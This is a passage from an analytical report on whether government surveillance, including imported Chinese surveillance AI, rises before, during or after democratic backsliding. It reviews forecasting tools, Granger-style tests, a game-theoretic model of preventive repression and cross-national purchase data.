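Some episodes had no close enough match, so one search produced 28 matched pairs and another 48. For each search, van Lit tested whether the free feature differed systematically between the matched countries that declined and those that did not. Only one of the 21 features, how sharply opinions clashed on major political issues, differed in all six versions of the statistical model. Countries where opinions clashed less sharply were less likely to begin declining. No formal institution showed a comparable effect, although van Lit warns that the samples are small and that failing to find an effect does not show there is none.

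The result on polarization is fairly fragile. In 21 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance, and the six versions of the model all use the same matches, so they are not independent tests. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version, an improvement of 0.1 on the polarization scale could reduce the odds of decline by anywhere from about 20% to 96%. Some of the matches are also not close. In the least successful of the 21 searches, only 13 of 41 matches had a total difference within the 0.1 tolerance.

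Van Lit did not test surveillance, but the method would suit it. Researchers could match countries on their courts, legislatures and civil society and see whether monitoring had grown more in those about to decline. However, Van Lit allows matches from different years, which is reasonable for legislative oversight but not for technology. Governments had far more social media to monitor in 2013 than in 2004, so Albania in 2013 would probably appear to monitor more than a match from 2004, for reasons unrelated to its politics. Requiring matches from the same years would solve this, but the matches would be worse because there would be fewer candidates.

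Researchers can use a matched sample to test whether monitoring distinguishes declining countries from stable ones with similar institutions. They can't use the sample alone to estimate what share of alarms would be right, because choosing one stable country for every declining one sets the base rate at an artificial 50%. For that estimate, they need the real base rate from another source.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a false alarm. Van Lit compares some stable democracies to a driver who wears no seatbelt but has never had an accident, because no leader has yet tried to dismantle them. In other countries, a leader has tried and failed. If that leader had expanded monitoring first, the expansion would count as a false alarm, even though it correctly signaled the attempt.

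### Forecasts that already exist

Even a sign that passes these tests may add nothing to what forecasters already know. The main benchmark is Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART), a forecasting tool in V-Dem's *V-Forecast*. V-Dem classifies every country as a closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy or liberal democracy. PART estimates the risk that a country will drop at least one category within two years.

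PART estimates risk from more than 400 variables, measured in the year before the forecast period, that cover political institutions, national income, population, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict. It takes the simple average of the estimates from three models. One is a regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful variables, and the other two each combine many decision trees.

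To test the models, V-Dem imitated real forecasting. It trained them on data from 1970 to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year of training data and repeated the process. V-Dem reports two scores for test forecasts covering 2010 to 2019:

- AUC-ROC was 0.85. This is the probability that a country about to drop a category received a higher risk estimate than one that was not. Guessing scores 0.50.
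- AUC-PR was 0.45. This is roughly the share of alarms that prove right, averaged over every level of sensitivity. A forecast that gave all countries the same risk would score about 0.04, the base rate.

The second score is more relevant to anyone who has to act on alarms, because AUC-ROC ignores how rare the event is. A model can have a high AUC-ROC even if most of its alarms are false. Lahiri and Yang show that the gap between the two ways of counting false alarms depends on how rare the event is and how readily the forecaster predicts it. The surveillance sign in the invented example would have an AUC-ROC of 0.74, which is clearly better than guessing but clearly worse than PART.

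PART is probably better at detecting declines that are already under way than at predicting new ones. *Varieties of Forecasts*, the working paper that introduced the project, gives Hungary as an example of the transitions PART is meant to forecast. Hungary's score had been falling for almost ten years by the time V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy in 2018, and predicting a reclassification is fairly easy when the score is already approaching the boundary. PART also forecasts autocracies becoming more autocratic, so its overall accuracy may not hold for democracies alone. Its published forecasts stop at 2022–2023, and V-Dem says the models are too complex to show which variables drive the predictions.

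The Democratic Space Barometer, V-Dem's other tool, forecasts events closer to the start of backsliding. It divides democratic governance into six "spaces": associational, economic, electoral, governing, individual and informational. A space counts as closing when its index falls in one year by more than a threshold set for that space, even if the country stays in the same category. *2022-2023 Forecasts*, by Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, ranks 169 countries by their risk of closing in each space. A surveillance measure might do better here, for instance by improving forecasts for the informational space but not the electoral one.

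Some forecasters already use data from the Digital Society Project, the source of the yearly monitoring score. *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) updates a Kofi Annan Foundation index that combines these data with V-Dem and World Bank data to forecast electoral violence. But a model with many inputs can be accurate even if one of them contributes nothing. Finding out whether surveillance data improve forecasts requires a test like the one in Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*. It compares the forecasts of a baseline model, built from a small set of predictors that earlier theory singled out, with those of models built around particular themes. The same test could include a model built around surveillance.

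Human forecasters are another benchmark. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes a collection of 153 questions about American democracy on the prediction site Metaculus, where users' combined estimates can change as soon as news breaks. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that experts were too pessimistic overall, and that scholars of American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate.

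### What a fair test requires

A surveillance measure is useful as a leading indicator only if it improves forecasts for years not used to build the model. With hundreds of variables and few declines, some combination will always fit the past. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, explain why common shortcuts fail. Splitting the data at random puts later years in the training set, so the model learns from the future. Testing on one short period is risky because it may contain hardly any events. A model that forecasts no conflict for two quiet years will look accurate even if it cannot predict conflict. They recommend a series of tests, each on years later than those used for training.

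A test of surveillance data should also use only years after the data were published. The Digital Society Project first published its scores in 2019, so a test that "forecasts" a decline in 2012 from the 2010 monitoring score uses a number that did not exist in 2010. Real forecasts from these scores could therefore start only in about 2019. At the rate in the invented example, three two-year periods since then would contain about 15 new declines, enough to detect a very strong indicator but not a modest one.

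### Testing which came first

Researchers who want to know whether surveillance precedes decline often use a test named after the economist Clive Granger. It asks whether past surveillance helps predict democracy once past democracy is already in the equation. With D for a country's democracy score, S for its surveillance score and t for the year, a simple version is

D(t) = a + b₁D(t−1) + b₂D(t−2) + c₁S(t−1) + c₂S(t−2) + error

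If c₁ and c₂ are both zero, past surveillance adds nothing to the prediction. The b terms are essential because declining countries tend to keep declining. Without them, surveillance that grew because of the decline would appear to predict the rest of it. Researchers then swap D and S to see whether past decline predicts later surveillance, and it is possible for each to predict the other.

*Beyond Coefficients* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) applied a more flexible form of the test to 16 components of democracy in 139 countries. The researchers trained a model on data from 1990–2019, then removed one predictor at a time and checked whether the forecasts for 2020–2024 became worse. The predictions depended mostly on past values of the same component. In forecasting the right to vote, a measure of equal access seemed to matter more than one of equal protection, but removing it made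 no statistically significant difference, perhaps because other variables contained the same information. Removing equal protection did make the forecasts significantly worse, but the average error grew by less than a hundredth of one per cent. A surveillance measure could therefore pass a test like this and still improve forecasts too little to be useful for issuing warnings.

A null result can also mislead. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, re-examined a model of democratization in 113 countries. In a standard linear version, national income had no direct effect on democracy. In a more flexible version, the effect was negative at low incomes and positive at high incomes, which a single coefficient had averaged to nearly zero. The flexible version also showed feedback from democracy to civil society and the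 rule of law that was absent from the linear results. The effect of surveillance may well vary in a similar way. If it helps rulers weaken democracy where courts are weak but makes no difference where they are strong, a test that pools all countries could show very little effect.

More flexible models need longer series, however. Coppedge and colleagues had data from 1900 to 2001. Because institutions change slowly, they based each forecast on the previous eight years, whereas most such studies use one or two. The monitoring score covers only 26 years. Using eight of them as history leaves 18 forecasts per country, and holding back five years for testing leaves 13 for training.

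Yearly data also hide the order of events within a year. If a government passes a surveillance law in March and removes judges in October, both appear in the same row. Monthly data would help. Soltani and colleagues use news reports from more than 60 countries to count events such as arrests, censorship and purges of officials each month. These counts improved their forecasts of armed conflict and of American travel warnings. Those outcomes are more sudden than backsliding, so the gain might be smaller for a decline that takes years.

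More fundamentally, the test controls only for decline already recorded in the democracy score. The Electoral Democracy Index leaves out the courts, so if monitoring grew after an attack on judges but before one on the press, it would still seem to predict a decline that had already begun. Adding a measure of judicial independence would fix this case, but not one in which the first moves were too subtle to change any index.

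Even a clean result would show only that surveillance helps predict decline. Coppedge and colleagues say that a variable may be necessary for accurate forecasts and still reflect an unmeasured common cause. A warning sign can have this limitation and still be useful, as long as the common cause keeps producing both surveillance and decline. If governments began buying monitoring tools for other reasons, such as falling prices or a neighbour having them, the sign would appear in many more countries that were not about to decline, and its likelihood ratio would drop towards 1.

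## Why monitoring might rise before, with or after backsliding

Statistical tests can show that monitoring tends to rise before democracy declines, but they can't show why, and whether the pattern is likely to last depends on the reason. There are two arguments for opposite orders. In one, a leader who plans to weaken institutions builds up monitoring first. In the other, the leader must deal with the courts and the legislature before it is safe to monitor opponents.

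### The argument that monitoring comes first

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A leader who plans to weaken institutions expects resistance.
2. Resistance is cheapest to stop before it organises.
3. Stopping it that early requires knowing who will organise it.
4. The leader therefore builds up monitoring first.

A leader who plans to replace judges or rewrite election law has reason to expect resistance, but some elected leaders had little to fear at the start. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) note in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* that Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador came to power promising a better kind of democracy, and that prominent politicians and journalists endorsed such movements. A popular leader with a legislative majority may see no need to spy on anyone. Other leaders may have no plan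 and take each step because the last one worked.

The claim that opposition is easiest to prevent early comes mainly from research on dictatorships. A dictator who waits until mass protests begin has to shoot the protesters, negotiate with them or leave office. In a democracy, much of the opposition has organised long before the leader takes office. Parties already have members and money, newspapers have readers, and courts can block a new law within days. The leader can weaken these institutions but is too late to stop them from forming.

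*How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) supports the third premise, arguing that knowing what people think, do or plan "logically precedes" controlling them. But governments need not buy new monitoring tools first. Elected leaders already know who many of their opponents are, because opponents in a democracy campaign under their own names. Governments can also hinder organisers without identifying them. Dragu and Lupu suggest in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that Russia restricted Twitter and Facebook early in the war in Ukraine partly to stop people coordinating protests. The premise is most convincing for opponents the government doesn't yet know about, such as the founders of a new student movement.

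Even if all three premises hold, building up monitoring first may be dangerous for the leader, because somebody else has to operate it. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, model the relationship between an authoritarian ruler and the security agents who watch for threats. The agents can use their influence to take some of the ruler's benefits from power, or they can enrich themselves through corruption that does not directly reduce those benefits. The ruler is more likely to survive when agents can only use political influence than when they can also be corrupt, because corruption distorts their incentive to prevent threats. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, similarly conclude that when corruption and similar problems grow, higher security spending can accompany a lower capacity to repress.

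An elected leader also inherits a security service whose officers may be loyal to the constitution or to a rival, so it would make sense for the leader to change who runs the service before giving it better tools. War on the Rocks reports that leaders in Venezuela, Russia, Hungary and Turkey "sooner or later" encroached on their secret services. The dismissal of an intelligence chief might therefore be an earlier sign than a new surveillance system, and it is usually easier to date.

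### Dragu and Lupu's model of preventive repression

Dragu and Lupu (2021) present the most developed theory behind the monitoring-first argument in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. They use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask whether digital technology helps authoritarian governments or their opponents.

The model has two players, an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means finding, monitoring and obstructing possible opponents before they can mobilise. The opposition chooses how much effort to put into organising protests, strikes and riots. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The government receives 1 if it stays in power and 0 if it falls, and the opposition receives the reverse. Each side's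 effort reduces its own payoff.

The government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then succeeds. In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, the government's effort, R, is also the probability that it stops the opposition from organising. The opposition's effort, P, is the probability that it brings down the government if it does get to organise. So:

Probability that the government falls = (1 − R) × P

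The government's effort, R, reduces its payoff by R²/2t, and the opposition's effort, P, reduces its payoff by P²/2t, where t is the level of digital technology. Because effort is squared, each additional unit reduces the payoff by more than the last. As technology improves, the same effort reduces the payoff less for both sides, since the phones that help activists coordinate also help the police locate them.

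Each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other:

R = t × P

P = t × (1 − R)

The government represses more if it expects more organising, while the opposition organises less if it expects more repression. Only one pair of choices satisfies both equations, R = t²/(1 + t²) and P = t/(1 + t²). The results for five levels of technology are:

| Technology (t) | Government prevents organising (R) | Opposition succeeds if it organises (P) | Government falls |
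|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

At first, better technology puts the government in more danger. The risk peaks at about 32% when t is roughly 0.58, and then declines. Between that point and t = 1, the opposition still increases its effort, but prevention improves faster. Beyond t = 1, the opposition also reduces its effort because it expects to fail. The numbers have no real-world scale, so we cannot use the model to determine which side of the peak any country is on.

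Better technology always increases preventive repression in the general model, which doesn't depend on these particular formulas. This is true even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more organising and responds in advance. If the technology helps only the government, the government's risk of losing power also always declines. Dragu and Lupu suggest automated face recognition as an example, since it may be of little use to opposition groups.

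Governments would therefore want to block technology that helps only their opponents and adopt technology that helps only themselves. Those that can choose in this way are more likely to stay in power. Dragu and Lupu point out that researchers can often see which technologies a government promotes or blocks, even when they cannot see the effect on its survival.

The model predicts more surveillance, more censorship and tighter limits on speech and movement. It also suggests that killings and mass arrests may become rarer because fewer protests grow large enough to provoke them. Dragu and Lupu offer China as a possible example, where most protests involve no more than a few hundred people and target local officials. A decline in state violence could therefore mean that the government is getting better at preventing protests, but an observer who looked only at violence would mistake it for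 an improvement in human rights.

The model assumes that repression discourages organising. If surveillance made people angry enough to organise, the opposition's effort might rise with repression instead of falling. Evidence for this from Communist Poland has weakened. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected their study, which had linked a larger secret police presence to more protests and less sabotage. To separate cause from correlation, they had used differences between communities in how many Catholic priests the secret police had corrupted. In the corrected test, the link to protests is small and no longer statistically significant, while the link to less sabotage remains. They note that the test uses few observations and is only one of several pieces of evidence.

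Dragu and Lupu also assume that the government is already authoritarian. Their model has no courts to capture, no election to win and no voters who might object to spying. Security agents carry out the government's choice, although the cost of repression can include some losses from agents who serve it badly. Most importantly for early warning, the model doesn't predict whether monitoring will rise before or after an attack on the courts. It compares how much repression to expect at different levels of technology. Dragu and Lupu get the same results if the government moves first and the opposition sees its choice imperfectly, but that version has no democratic institutions to attack either.

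An extension of the model supports the opposite order. Dragu and Lupu conclude that stronger legal constraints, by making preventive repression harder, would lead to less of it and more open dissent. Weakening the courts would therefore make prevention easier, much as buying better technology would, and the government would do more of it. A leader who responded in this way would increase monitoring after capturing the courts.

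### The argument that courts and legislatures come first

Spying on opponents is risky while other state bodies can expose or forbid it. An independent judge can refuse a warrant or strike down a surveillance law, and a legislature can question the head of the security service in public. A scandal could end a leader's career before the leader has changed any institution. Courts can also obstruct a leader's attempt to control the security service. Israel's Supreme Court ruled the dismissal of the head of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, unlawful. According to War on the Rocks, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defied the ruling and pressed ahead with a nominee who had close ties to his inner circle and no record in intelligence or law enforcement.

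Monitoring might also rise after backsliding because democracy gives leaders much of the information that dictators have to spy for. Schlumberger and colleagues describe elections as traditional "opinion barometers", and a free press reports who is angry and about what. Once a government rigs elections and frightens critics, people begin to hide their views. Dictators then cannot tell whether people really support them or only pretend to, a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe identified and Dragu and Lupu discuss. Backsliding may therefore create a need for monitoring.

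The best evidence for the courts-first order comes from Sato and colleagues, who studied 69 completed declines in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They compared 31 indicators in three groups: horizontal accountability, pressure from the media and civil society, and accountability through elections and parties. For every pair of indicators, they counted how often one scored higher than the other during the declines. If one was higher in more than half of the observations, they inferred that it usually fell later. On average, horizontal accountability fell first, then pressure from the media and civil society, then accountability through elections and parties. They found the same order in the later version of the study.

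The method infers the order of change from the level of the scores, so a legislature that had always been weak could look like one that had weakened early. Sato and colleagues concluded that starting levels did not explain the differences they found between historical periods, but starting levels could still affect the overall order. None of the 31 indicators measures surveillance, so the timing of monitoring has to come from other data.

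The order also varied between countries. The media and civil society tended to decline earlier where democracy had lasted longer, while the independence of the high court and the election authority tended to decline earlier in countries with less democratic experience. Sato and colleagues suggest that strong courts and election authorities lead governments in long-established democracies to attack more vulnerable targets first. If governments monitor journalists and activists to weaken them, monitoring should rise earlier in these democracies than in young ones. This prediction can be tested, though established democracies also have the courts and newspapers most likely to expose the spying.

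Hellmeier and colleagues compared eight of the most severe declines from 2010 to 2020. According to Sato and colleagues' summary, governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they tried to change formal institutions such as elections. This finding does not necessarily contradict the courts-first order, because the courts may have weakened even earlier.

The argument that governments weaken the courts before they expand surveillance is much stronger for the political use of surveillance than for the capacity to carry it out. A government does not need a compliant court to buy cameras for fighting crime or to require SIM card registration to prevent fraud, and independent judges may well approve both. This argument and the argument that surveillance comes first would both be partly right if a government acquired the equipment before attacking the courts and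 used it against opponents afterwards.

A leader might also pursue the courts and the security services at the same time. The Israel Democracy Institute lists the judiciary and the police, security, intelligence and prosecution agencies among the highest-priority targets. It says that leaders usually gain control quietly, through appointments and dismissals that they try to present as lawful. Monitoring and backsliding would then rise together, and yearly data could not show which came first. There is little evidence on this, and Gill notes in *Intelligence and authoritarians* that the large literature on backsliding includes little analysis of its effects on intelligence agencies.

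### Four causal patterns

The same sequence of events can have different causes. Four patterns cover most of the possibilities:

| Causal pattern | Timing it predicts | Could monitoring serve as a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring leads to backsliding | Monitoring rises first | Yes, and limiting it would reduce the danger |
| Backsliding leads to monitoring | Monitoring rises after courts or legislatures weaken | Too late for the start of backsliding, but perhaps in time for entrenchment |
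| Unrest produces both | Both rise after unrest, in either order | Only if it adds to what the unrest already shows |
| A ruler's prior intent produces both | Both follow the ruler's arrival in office, in either order | Yes, if monitoring comes first and reveals intentions that were not already known |

If monitoring itself leads to backsliding, it should do so even when the government that has it did not seek it out. Suppose a moderate government builds a national face-recognition network and then loses an election to a party that is hostile to the courts. If the network makes resistance easier to prevent, the new government should go further in weakening the courts than a similar one that inherited nothing. The network would be a very early sign that the country is vulnerable, but it could not show who would win the election or what they would do. Inherited systems also help researchers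 separate the effect of monitoring from the ruler's intentions, because the new ruler did not choose to buy them.

Even if backsliding leads to monitoring, a rise in monitoring can still help predict what comes next. For example, a government that has captured the courts may monitor opposition parties before it interferes with elections. An observer who noticed the monitoring would have missed the start of the decline but might still have a year or two before the next election. The value of this warning depends on how often governments capture the courts but go no further. If nearly all of them go on to interfere with elections, the capture of the courts is sufficient warning, and monitoring adds little.

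Unrest can push a government towards both more monitoring and weaker institutions. Dragu and Lupu describe how Egypt under President Sisi expanded internet surveillance and preventive repression, having learned from the protests that brought down Hosni Mubarak in 2011. In democracies, unrest may give leaders a reason or an excuse to declare a state of emergency and bypass normal checks. *Autocratization by Decree* found that 60 democracies studied from 1974 to 2016 were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, an increase that would turn a 4% risk into 7%. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also links emergencies to faster erosion in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey.

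Neither study isolates the effect of unrest. Governments also declare emergencies after disasters and terrorist attacks, and a leader who already wants to escape checks may declare one for that purpose. The order in which monitoring and backsliding appear after unrest may mean very little, because it could depend on whether a procurement contract takes longer to approve than an emergency law. The next section examines whether governments buy surveillance tools after unrest.

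Unrest can also produce false alarms. In his 1978 account of democratic breakdown, which Sato and colleagues use as their starting point, the political scientist Juan Linz described democratic governments that limited civil liberties to contain violent anti-democratic movements. Such a government might expand monitoring to protect democracy, but to an outside observer its purchase would look the same as one by a government that wanted to end democracy. Linz's account also suggests that even well-meant restrictions can damage a democracy's legitimacy.

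Prior intent is the hardest cause to observe, but signs of it can appear before a leader takes office. In *Walking the Talk*, Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2023) built an Anti-Pluralism Index from expert ratings of nearly 2,000 parties in 169 countries between 1970 and 2019. The index combines weak commitment to the democratic process, demonising opponents, encouraging political violence and disrespect for minority rights. Commitment to the democratic process has the most weight, four times that of demonising opponents. They found that a party's score before it won power was strongly related to later democratic decline.

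Hindsight may have influenced these ratings, as it may have influenced the expert scores for monitoring. If the relationship is real, however, monitoring is useful as a sign of intent only if it adds information beyond the party's rhetoric. The rhetoric would normally give the earlier warning, because campaign speeches come before elections and purchases usually come after them. Monitoring would add most where a leader had campaigned as a moderate. Researchers could test whether it adds anything by comparing new governments with similar anti-pluralism scores and checking whether those that expanded monitoring were more likely to attack the courts.

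## What cross-national studies show about timing

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, with no clear rise in purchases beforehand. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found this in a large set of dated deals, probably the best cross-national evidence on when governments acquire such tools. The data are much weaker evidence of whether the purchases come before or after democracy declines. Research on the order in which institutions weaken covers that decline in detail but leaves out surveillance.

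### How researchers dated the purchases

Beraja and colleagues started with the 1,300 citations behind Feldstein's 2019 index. Only 313 referred to an actual trade deal, so they also searched the websites and press coverage of the companies involved. They then did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. Software extracted the seller's country, the buyer's country and the year, and research assistants checked the results. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, exported from 36 countries to 136. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals.

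The deals have recorded dates, so they are less prone to hindsight bias than expert scores. But they leave out secret contracts, because companies announce the sales they want to publicise. They also leave out equipment that a country makes for itself, which hides much of what China and the United States own. Some buyers are private companies, which often but not always supply governments, and one entry is a German firm's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. The researchers could find prices for only about 5% of the deals, so they usually could not tell a small trial from a national network.

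### Purchases rise in the year of unrest

The study treats a country as an autocracy or weak democracy if it scores below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. For these countries, the researchers tested whether unrest in a given year was associated with a Chinese deal that year or in the two years before or after. They compared each country with itself in other years and removed changes common to all countries, such as falling prices. The year before the unrest was the baseline.

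The figures below are changes in the probability of a deal when unrest is one standard deviation higher, with standard errors in brackets. The estimates control for each country's time trend, total trade and national income.

| Timing of the deal | Without controls | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the unrest | −0.025 (0.021) | −0.020 (0.022) |
| One year before | baseline | baseline |
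| Same year | 0.073 (0.041) | 0.097 (0.048) |
| One year after | −0.024 (0.013) | −0.016 (0.013) |
| Two years after | 0.007 (0.013) | 0.024 (0.016) |

Greater unrest raises the probability of a deal in the same year by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because the estimate without controls misses the usual 5% significance threshold and the one with all controls only just passes it.

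Beraja and colleagues conclude that governments do not buy in anticipation of unrest. They base this on a single comparison between purchases two years before the unrest and one year before it. The estimate in the first row of the table is slightly negative, meaning purchases were a little higher one year before than two years before. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a rise of about six percentage points, nearly as large as the main result. The test also could not detect a build-up that began three or four years before the unrest.

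The measure of unrest is broad. It counts 18.4 million events from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. Protests and violence count as unrest, but so do demands, expressions of disapproval, investigations and coercion. One sample headline reports that police in Laos arrested eight activists who were planning protests. Some of the "unrest" is therefore government repression. If much of it is, the result partly reflects governments buying surveillance AI during crackdowns, and those purchases give no advance warning of the crackdowns.

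Several comparisons support the view that these purchases have a political purpose. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more of China's other advanced technologies in those years or receive more Chinese infrastructure investment, though their purchases of Chinese weapons followed a pattern similar to their purchases of surveillance AI. The estimate for American surveillance AI in the year of unrest is also positive, but it is too imprecise to show whether governments facing unrest treat the two suppliers differently.

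### Elections deteriorate, but the order is unclear

Beraja and colleagues then asked whether countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also had worse elections. They built an index from NELDA, a dataset on elections in democracies and autocracies. The index covers the fairness of elections, media bias, violence and unrest around the vote, and the presence and findings of election monitors. For each country, they compared its average in 2005–2007 with its average around 2020.

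Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, importing one standard deviation more during unrest was associated with a fall of 0.556 on the index (standard error 0.209). That is a large difference, since the index has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 among these countries, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.0. Controlling for total imports, total unrest, trade and national income gives estimates between 0.526 and 0.704. The researchers found no decline in 45 mature democracies, where the sign of the estimate depends on the controls.

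The estimate for American technology is similar but noisier, a fall of 0.671 with a standard error of 0.360. Tracking only Chinese exports might therefore miss some of the countries that matter. The buyer's political system seems more informative than the seller's nationality.

This comparison cannot show whether the purchases or the decline came first, because it adds up all the purchases and compares only the beginning and end of the period. A government that bought face recognition in 2010 and rigged elections from 2015 would look the same as one that rigged elections from 2010 and bought face recognition in 2015, if both purchases came during unrest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) also notes that trade data of this kind cannot show whether buying the systems speeds up decline or decline makes leaders want them. Beraja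 and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's move towards greater political control, and do not claim that the imports cause the decline.

The individual parts of the index complicate that interpretation. The part on fair elections is closest to what backsliding means, because it includes whether the opposition could run and whether the government harassed it, but it shows no clear relationship with imports. The relationship is strongest for the part on peaceful elections, which falls by 0.774 (standard error 0.197), followed by the part on monitors, which falls by 0.473 (0.107).

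Peaceful elections are a poor measure of backsliding in this test because a country's score gets worse if riots follow an election or civilians die shortly before it. The researchers are therefore relating purchases made during unrest to an outcome that partly measures unrest. The relationship remained after they controlled for the total amount of unrest, so this overlap probably doesn't explain all of it. But the result is weaker evidence that governments were rigging elections than the overall figure suggests.

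Governments are the buyers in "smart city" deals, which are among the easiest purchases for outsiders to notice. Yet when only these deals were counted, the fall in the index shrank to 0.206, with a standard error of 0.240, making it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The three years after a purchase

A supplementary analysis comes closer to testing order. It covers about 1,050 country-years in autocracies and weak democracies and relates imports in one year to the average quality of elections over the following three years. Imports and unrest are both measured in standard deviations, and the model lets the relationship between imports and elections depend on how much unrest there was:

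Later election quality = 0.028 × imports + 0.009 × unrest − 0.106 × (imports × unrest) + other terms

When unrest is average, the second and third terms are zero, and an increase of one standard deviation in imports goes with a rise of 0.028 in later election quality, which is too small to distinguish from zero (standard error 0.019). When unrest is one standard deviation above average, the same increase in imports goes with a fall of 0.078 (0.028 − 0.106). When unrest is two standard deviations above average, the fall is 0.184.

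In these data, somewhat worse elections therefore follow a purchase only when it is made during unusual unrest. Unrest by itself had no clear relationship with later elections, so an observer may learn something from the combination that they couldn't learn from unrest alone, which is already easy to see. The interaction is similar for smart city deals (−0.121 instead of −0.106), although those deals showed no clear relationship in the long comparison.

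The effect is modest, since a fall of 0.078 is about an eighth of the index's standard deviation among these countries. The model also doesn't include the recent quality of elections, as a Granger test requires. It gives each country its own time trend, which accounts for a steady decline but not a recent acceleration. If a government began to manipulate elections and then bought surveillance AI during the protests that followed, the purchase would still seem to predict worse elections.

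The two analyses also differ on which outcomes get worse. Monitoring by outsiders clearly worsens with imports only in the long comparison, and the fairness of elections only in the three-year analysis. The peacefulness of elections is the only outcome that clearly worsens in both. This pattern could arise because some effects take longer than others, or because the separate estimates are unstable.

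### Whether heavy importers stay undemocratic

Beraja and colleagues also examined which autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies, dividing the countries by how much Chinese surveillance AI each had imported during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy (5%), compared with 5 of the 23 lighter importers (22%). The researchers say the sample is small, but that the purchases, together with weaker elections and weapons imports, may entrench undemocratic regimes.

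If imports made no difference, the six transitions among the 44 countries would fall this unevenly between the two groups about 19% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, so the gap could well be chance. The result is also very sensitive to individual cases. If one more of the six transitions had been among the heavier importers instead of the lighter ones, the figure would be about 67%.

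Even if the gap is real, it adds little to a forecast. An observer who knew nothing about imports would expect 38 of the 44 countries (86%) not to become consolidated democracies, and among heavy importers the share is 95%. Most of these regimes would probably have stayed as they were regardless of what they imported.

The purchases in this comparison also may not have come before the political outcome. A country that democratised early in the period would have had less reason to buy tools of control during later unrest, so it could have imported few of them because it had become a democracy. Nor does failure to become a democracy measure entrenchment, since a country's rulers can lose power repeatedly without it democratising, for instance through a series of coups.

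### Which institutions weaken first

If monitoring does grow alongside a wider drive for control, it would help to know which institutions usually weaken first. Sato and colleagues found that horizontal accountability usually does. They used pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology. They put all 31 indicators on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher is better, and merged consecutive years in which no indicator changed, which reduced 258 country-years to 204 distinct states. One indicator "dominates" another if it scores higher in more than half of the states. For each indicator, they subtracted the number of others it dominates from the number that dominate it. A high result means the indicator tends to fall early.

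In the 62 declines that ended in democratic breakdown, for example, oversight of the executive scored 23 because 23 other indicators dominated it and it dominated none. Suffrage scored −24 because it dominated 24 others and none dominated it. The average scores are about 14 for horizontal accountability, 3 for the media and civil society, and −12 for elections and parties.

Because the method merges the years, it cannot measure how long people would have to respond, even if it finds the correct order. A government that weakens its legislature ten years before it weakens its elections looks the same as one that does so a year before. Sato and colleagues merged the years deliberately, so that countries declining at different speeds would be comparable.

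A more serious problem, already mentioned, is that the method infers order from levels. The two columns below, from separate parts of the study, show how much this matters. The averages cover all the declines, while the domination scores cover only those that ended in breakdown.

| Indicator | Average level (0 to 4) | Domination score |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the executive | 2.06 | 23 |
| Harassment of journalists | 2.13 | 22 |
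| Legislature investigates in practice | 2.14 | 20 |
| Government censorship of the media | 2.32 | 17 |
| Independence of the high court | 2.37 | 14 |
| Compliance with the high court | 2.74 | 6 |
| Repression of civil society | 2.91 | 0 |
| Free and fair elections | 3.29 | −11 |
| Suffrage | 3.95 | −24 |

The order of decline in these nine cases exactly matches the order of average levels. Suffrage comes last partly because almost every adult in almost every modern democracy can vote, and still can as the democracy declines. Harassment of journalists looks like one of the earliest changes, but its scores varied relatively little (a standard deviation of 0.56), so journalists in many of these countries may have faced considerable harassment before the decline began.

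This affects the study's finding about recent declines. From 1994 onwards, the media and civil society seem to weaken later than in earlier periods, while the courts seem to weaken earlier, with the domination score for high court independence rising from 5 to 18. Sato and colleagues note that the media and civil society indicators started from higher levels in the recent period, and infer that they had not fallen before the episodes began. Under this method, however, a higher starting level is enough to make an indicator appear to weaken late.

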